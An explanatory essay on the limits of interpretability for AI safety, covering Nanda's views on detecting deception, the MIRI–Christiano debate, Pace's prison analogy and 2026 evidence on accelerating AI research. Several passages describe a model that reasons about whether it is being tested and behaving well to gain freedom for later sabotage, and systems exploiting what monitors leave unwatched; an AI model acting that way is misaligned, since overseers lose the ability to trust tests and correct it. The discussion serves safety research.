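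Some of Nanda's reasons for doubt apply even if the system isn't hiding anything. The tools miss some features and describe others wrongly, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check their account against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guessed that abilities as important as deception would be among the tidier mechanisms, but he couldn't be sure.

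He thought interpretability was better at showing that a system is deceptive than at showing that it isn't. Finding a deceptive mechanism can settle the question, but researchers who find none may have missed it. It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90 percent or 99.99 percent of a network before the absence of evidence meant much. Barnett worried that a clever system might learn to make its processing hard for particular tools to read.

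Nanda still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards. Its value then depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Three checks that each miss one deceptive system in ten will together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated, which would match the 99.9 percent he tentatively suggested as a standard of high reliability. But if the same systems get past all three checks, the checks together will still miss one in ten.

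He was pessimistic mainly about superintelligence and about research done by people. He didn't think he could predict what huge numbers of AIs doing research might discover, and he thought even imperfect methods could help a lot with the powerful systems that would come before superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. Probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and when one flags a problem, it can trigger a slower check that uses more compute.

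Developers have begun to use internal evidence, so far mostly to supplement behavioural tests rather than replace them. Anthropic's auditing agent, which can use interpretability tools, chat and training data, found notable behaviours in real models as well as in the planted cases. Much of what the company learned about Claude 4 came from a different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once. The audit that Treutlein and colleagues tested in 2026 also relied on transcripts.

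Looking inside a model may be most useful for checking whether behavioural tests can be trusted. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, one saboteur's written reasoning considered whether a request was real or a test, and whether behaving well in a test could earn it more freedom to do damage later, much like the agent that goes to corner A until training is over. This model had learned sabotage from its training and did not hide its reasoning, but a model that reasoned the same way without writing it down could pass every behavioural test.

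Nanda had suggested altering a model's activity so that it no longer detects that it is being tested, then seeing whether it behaves differently. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on work at Anthropic on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model. Simple steering, which adds a list of numbers to the model's activity much as researchers did with the Sokoban agents, had worked better than more complicated methods. If a steered model behaves worse, its good behaviour in ordinary tests was misleading. But a model that behaves just as well may still have detected the test in some other way, as the CoinRun agent could still detect buzzsaws after researchers had tried to blind it to them.

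## Whether understanding a system is enough to make it safe

Some critics thought a system might still be unsafe even if researchers could translate its entire network into readable code and knew that they had left nothing out. The translation would show the system's makers what they had built, but not necessarily how to fix it, and it wouldn't stop anyone else from building the same thing.

### Messy and principled AI

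Part of this doubt comes from a long disagreement between Christiano and MIRI, which Jessica Taylor described in January 2017. Christiano wanted to work out how to align messy AI, meaning whatever a search such as gradient descent finds that scores well. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted to develop principled AI, which would follow from a theory of good reasoning, something like probability theory.

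Both sides thought that a very intelligent system could have silly goals, that it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing failures one at a time would not solve the underlying problem. They disagreed about what would justify trusting a system.

Taylor used minimax to explain MIRI's answer. Someone could have invented minimax by noticing how people think during a game and making it systematic. A programmer who implements it knows in advance why it will choose a move, and a person could have chosen the move for the same reason. A chess network that learned from examples comes with no such explanation. Researchers did later find look-ahead inside one, but it had emerged in training and nobody had designed it.

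MIRI also worried about other systems that a search might find. Taylor's most extreme example was a short program that simulates physics and gives any civilization that evolves inside it access to a terminal. The civilization might work out how outsiders were using its output, and give them good answers until it could act on its own values. She guessed that such a program had more than a one in a billion chance of producing an unaligned AGI. The example is fanciful, but a search that rewards good answers does so regardless of why the system gives them.

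In Taylor's account, Christiano thought that almost every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a good reason, and nobody had found a good reason why people couldn't align messy AI. Safety researchers were a small minority in AI, so he didn't expect them to invent a rival technology that worked as well as the mainstream one. Gradient descent can make a system competent by finding weights that score well on competence, and he wanted a way to score alignment too. He also suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, in which case there would be no tidy theory of it.

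Scoring alignment takes oversight, and Taylor attributed to Christiano a rough estimate of how far oversight could stretch. With $X$ hours of work, a person might reliably supervise about

$$X^{3/2}$$

hours of work by an AI system, because only a sample of its decisions needs checking. On this estimate, 100 hours of oversight cover 1,000 hours of AI work, and 10,000 hours cover a million. The overseer could spend a day on a decision that took the system a second.

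Olah's research fits Christiano's plan, since the day an overseer spends on one decision is more useful if the overseer can see how the system reached it. MIRI saw the same research as an attempt to understand a kind of system that people shouldn't rely on in the first place.

One commenter called the choice between messy and principled AI a false dichotomy. The commenter thought the important question was whether people could prove that an algorithm was aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture with plenty of evidence for it. By that standard, a readable translation is only a start, because someone still has to define "aligned" and show that the code meets the definition.

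### MIRI's search for new foundations

In November 2018, Soares set out MIRI's plans for a different kind of AI. He predicted that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

If better interpretability let people translate a network into code, the network would no longer be opaque, but Soares also thought that nobody had the concepts needed to judge such a system. He was unsure what "optimization" meant, or what it meant to aim a system at a task. For instance, one reason not to fear AlphaGo is that it reasons only about a Go board. Some of the danger begins when a system reasons about the real world, and Soares couldn't say exactly what counts as doing that. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, despite many wrong beliefs, while a chess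 program that represents its board perfectly is not. An auditor with an AGI's complete code would still have to tell from the code whether the system was reasoning about the real world.

MIRI called its work on such problems *deconfusion*. Soares compared it to the history of infinity. At ten, he wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and he thought the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been just as confused. By 20 he could think about it clearly, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

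Later research on deception suggests that Soares had a point. Researchers have found features that respond to deception, but they still struggle to tell which test models are deceiving anyone. However, people may need to study real systems before they can form better concepts. Soares himself gave the example of Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism before Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Maxwell needed Faraday's experiments to develop his theory, and detailed studies of trained networks could similarly help researchers develop better concepts.

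MIRI's new research directions included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, designed from the start to produce systems that people could understand and align. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders couldn't judge how promising the work was. Soares hoped for methods that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, but he wasn't trying to match its efficiency or ease of use, and he said the algorithms wouldn't be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. Even if the search had succeeded completely, it would have faced Christiano's objection about competition, because a company that could build an AGI sooner with gradient descent would have had little reason to wait.

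### Pace's prison

*Useful does not mean secure*, Pace's November 2019 post, began as a reply to Shah, who expected better understanding of AI to lead to better AI, as it does in most of science and engineering. Pace thought this left out what makes AI unusual. A bridge that engineers don't understand well enough may fall down, but an AI system that isn't quite right is like a bridge that might look for its own weak points, hide them, and wait for a chance to bring down every other bridge.

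His main example was a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. The guards start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish any plotting. The work in block 17 improves, but inmates who were planning to dig a tunnel there now dig it in block 18. The guards can see more and get more useful work done, but the prison is no more secure.

The example shows why partial understanding works against accidents but may fail against an opponent. Suppose the guards watch nine blocks out of ten. They have a 90 percent chance of noticing a tap left running in a random block, but no chance of noticing a tunnel dug by an inmate who knows which block they don't watch. For a network, researchers would have to inspect every place where harmful reasoning could happen, which is close to Barnett's worry about systems that exploit whatever a tool leaves out.

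Pace's prison analogy probably understates the value of extra visibility. Each additional block the guards watch leaves the inmates with fewer and worse places to dig, and the last unwatched block may be a poor place for a tunnel.

His second argument applies even to a perfect translation. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he called the hope of turning a network into code as long as the Linux kernel "breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful". But he added that code is typically very hard to secure if its developers didn't build security into it. Soares had explained part of the reason when he compared alignment to computer security. A program might have a dozen small flaws, none serious by itself, that an attacker can chain together to break in. Someone who understands every line could miss the combination, because ordinary use never produces it.

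Pace also rejected the idea of fixing problems as they appear. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, had said that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add new terms to a system's objective. Fixing problems later works for bugs, but an attacker may get into a government's computers through a security hole before anyone notices the hole.

### Understanding that helps the builders

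Raymond Arnold, another member of the LessWrong team, worried that some understanding could be worse than none. If opaque methods can't produce an AGI, a moderate amount of insight might be enough to build one but not to align it. Hubinger doubted that opaque methods would fail, since evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. He thought research like Olah's would open new routes to AGI that were easier to align. If one of them turned out to be the quickest, even developers who ignored safety would take it, and so end up on a safer route.

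Olah didn't think interpretability was speeding up AI much at the time. His team had found a cluster of GoogLeNet neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature, which suggested adding more neurons there. Meanwhile, other researchers had built much better networks by adding layers more or less at random and trying a dozen other changes. But when he asked leading researchers what would make them care about interpretability, almost all of them wanted it to help them improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do this, which is also when it would start to make AI more capable.

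Steven Byrnes suggested that researchers could separate the benefits to safety from the benefits to capabilities. He argued that understanding a trained network's weights is good for safety, whereas understanding why a design or training method works mostly helps capabilities. Olah answered that many people expected the first kind of understanding to lead to the second. A typical experiment shows only whether a network got better or worse, and looking inside the network could explain why.

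### Never building the adversary

Shah agreed with Pace that anyone facing a powerful adversary needs security, but replied that people should avoid creating the adversary. His first choice was to build systems that try to do what people want. Failing that, people could limit how powerful the systems became or not build them at all. He wrote that planning to keep a hostile and much more powerful system secure "should be the last approach".

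He listed several ways in which the problem might never arise. Powerful systems might not pursue explicit goals, much as people often don't. Improving AI might make people more capable, as the internet did, so that no system ever gets far ahead of them. Or people might align a system slightly smarter than themselves and use it to help design the next one. He also suggested that quick fixes might be enough, but said he didn't like that argument.

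This changes what people need from interpretability. In Pace's prison analogy, they have to monitor systems that already want to escape. In Shah's plan, as in Hubinger's, they have to notice when an honest system starts to become adversarial. Their tools don't have to withstand an attack at that stage, but they have to be extremely reliable, because a system they miss may become an adversary later.

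MIRI agreed about the aim. Yudkowsky had written that no obtainable security could stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and that "the winning move is not to play". He proposed asking whether a system would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. He considered it a bug if the system would, even if it was still too weak to do harm. Likewise, software that would crash a space probe if all the other planets lined up has a bug, however unlikely that is.

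People disagreed about how hard it is to avoid producing a powerful adversary by accident. Yudkowsky thought this was most of the difficulty of alignment. He argued that a system that searches very hard for the best way to do something will find strange and extreme options its designers never pictured, even if it has no hostile intent. Designers therefore need a security expert's habits of thought long before they have an enemy.

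Shah found this helpful for understanding MIRI but expected less trouble. He hoped that AI would go wrong in ways that weren't catastrophic and that showed people what they had overlooked. He also expected useful systems to learn common sense and human caution, which would rule out most of the extreme options. He pointed out that it isn't hard to learn that people don't want to die. He accepted that a design that stayed safe through any sudden gain in ability would be better, but thought it would take much more time and effort, and that nobody knew whether people could spare them.

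Both sides thought an adversarial system was already a failure, even if it was well understood. Shah thought understanding a system helps because it can reveal a mistake in time to correct it. This is a more modest use than securing a finished system, and Pace's argument does little to undermine it.

### Extra safety without a guarantee

Shah had made a related point about Christiano's three ways of preventing catastrophic failure, which were adversarial training, verification and transparency. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a system fail and training it on them. Shah thought people might find every kind of failure this way but would have trouble knowing that they had. Verification means proving that a system always meets a specification, and nobody can write down a specification of what people want. Christiano hoped a trusted but slower overseer could stand in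 for the specification, but Shah thought consulting the overseer often enough would take a lot of resources. He said transparency "provides additional safety, rather than making any guarantees", because people probably can't be sure that their tools will reveal every way a system could fail.

A rough calculation shows what additional safety is worth. Imagine a system with 20 independent ways to fail catastrophically, each with a 1 percent chance of happening. The chance of at least one is

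$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

If interpretability tools let the developers find and remove 15 of the 20, the risk falls from 18 percent to about 5 percent. That would be a large benefit, though 5 percent is still far too high a risk of catastrophe. The calculation also applies only to accidents, and an adversary able to trigger any of the remaining five would need only one to cause a catastrophe.

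Barnett once compared the gaps in interpretability to the simplified physics that engineers use. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe without quantum mechanics because they don't expect the bridge to exploit small errors in their model. He soon decided that a deceptive system might exploit such errors. But the comparison still holds for systems that don't. Extra safety is enough in that situation, and Christiano and Shah both hoped to stay in it.

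Interpretability might also reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Dai, who was sceptical of most stories about solving alignment this way, accepted that it could help people notice when a system was unaligned. That would make people safer only if they then stopped using the system. Shah considered this a problem of social coordination, and he thought interpretability would not reveal some disasters at all. Even if every AI system honestly helped its owner, and researchers understood each one perfectly and found nothing wrong with it, competition between the owners could still lead them to sacrifice everything they valued except productivity.

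### Why so much depends on takeoff

Shah considered interpretability the most obvious thing for engineers to try, but his case for it, like his confidence in ordinary engineering, depended on a gradual takeoff. He told Dai that interpretability was unlikely to give people what they needed if they expected a discontinuous takeoff or wanted a proof that an AGI was safe.

If capability rises in small steps, each new system resembles one people have already studied. Methods that worked on the last system will probably work on the next, and when they fail, the system is unlikely to be powerful enough to do irreparable damage. If capability jumps, people have to rely on methods tested only on much weaker systems, and they may not get a second attempt. Olah's curve also makes gradual progress important, because his tools would help most if AI spent a long time near human level, where people could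 use them to prepare for later systems.

Writers often used "gradual" to mean both smooth and slow. Arnold found it helpful to talk about "continuous" and "hard" takeoff instead of "slow" and "fast", because a steady rise can still be very quick. This distinction matters for MIRI's position because Yudkowsky did expect sudden jumps, but he worried most about how capable AI would become and how quickly. His favourite example was AlphaZero, which started from nothing and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in less than a day. He told an interviewer that even if an AGI took a year to make comparable progress, that would still be a very short time.

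Shah's hope therefore depends on the steps being small and each lasting long enough for people to learn from it. Suppose a team needs eight months to study a new model properly, and a new one appears every six months. In a year, the team receives 16 months of work and falls four months behind. If new models appear every three months and the steps stay the same size, the team receives 32 months of work and falls 20 months behind.

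### MIRI after 2018

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the new research directions had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling them back. In a passage quoted in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that these directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. MIRI continued its older theoretical work.

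MIRI's failure supports Christiano's guess that a small group would struggle to invent a rival to mainstream methods, though it doesn't show that anyone can align messy AI. It also left critics of mainstream methods without a developed alternative to recommend. Other researchers couldn't learn much from what went wrong because MIRI had kept the details private.

Yudkowsky thought in these years that interpretability would come too late. In a group chat in September 2021, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he predicted that Olah would achieve far too little before AGI arrived. He thought researchers would have interesting pictures of a network's attention patterns, but would need to know whether the network was plotting to kill them. He still considered Olah exceptional for working on something that could matter.

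In June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that understanding a dangerous system might not be enough to prevent disaster. If one company understood such a system while it was still weak and refused to run it, another company could build something similar two years later and destroy the world. Better interpretability tools can't solve this problem by themselves, but clear evidence from inside a system might persuade other companies and governments to stop as well.

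MIRI came to put most of its effort into that kind of persuasion. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the institute thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until the world understood such systems far better. MIRI still cared about understanding them, but it no longer expected researchers to succeed without a halt.

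### How gradual progress looks in 2026

The research group Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of AI progress on four measures of ability. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it found that on three of them, the arrival of reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

The most detailed evidence on recent progress comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models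 About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the main figures, which depend a good deal on the method.

| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
| Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing that index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
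| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human involvement, but researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

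Doubling the pace is not the kind of jump Shah feared, and nothing in these figures resembles AlphaZero's single day. The steps still look fairly small to people who can see all of them, but outsiders can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single leap with the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The steady acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. An independent researcher who has to wait for a release therefore faces bigger steps than the developer does.

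The acceleration could also feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers to produce the overall doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from extra computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

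$$\sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, finding methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and finding them three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. If better models keep increasing this gain, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This forecast is very uncertain because it rests on a simple formula and assumes no bottleneck appears.

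Readers can't check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Several well-informed people also failed to predict the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected it to be substantial, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who are supposed to learn from each small step need to know how large the steps are, which is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

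Companies have tried to set thresholds for when to take more care. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have given the warning late, even though progress was fairly smooth.

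Interpretability researchers can use the same AI tools to work faster. In the earlier example, if a new model arrived every three months, a team that cut its study time from eight months to four would fall only four months behind each year, as it did before the pace doubled. It would have to speed up even more to catch up. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear right answers, where AI can try many approaches and keep whatever scores best. It is much harder to score whether someone has correctly understood a network, so interpretability research may not speed up as much as capabilities research.
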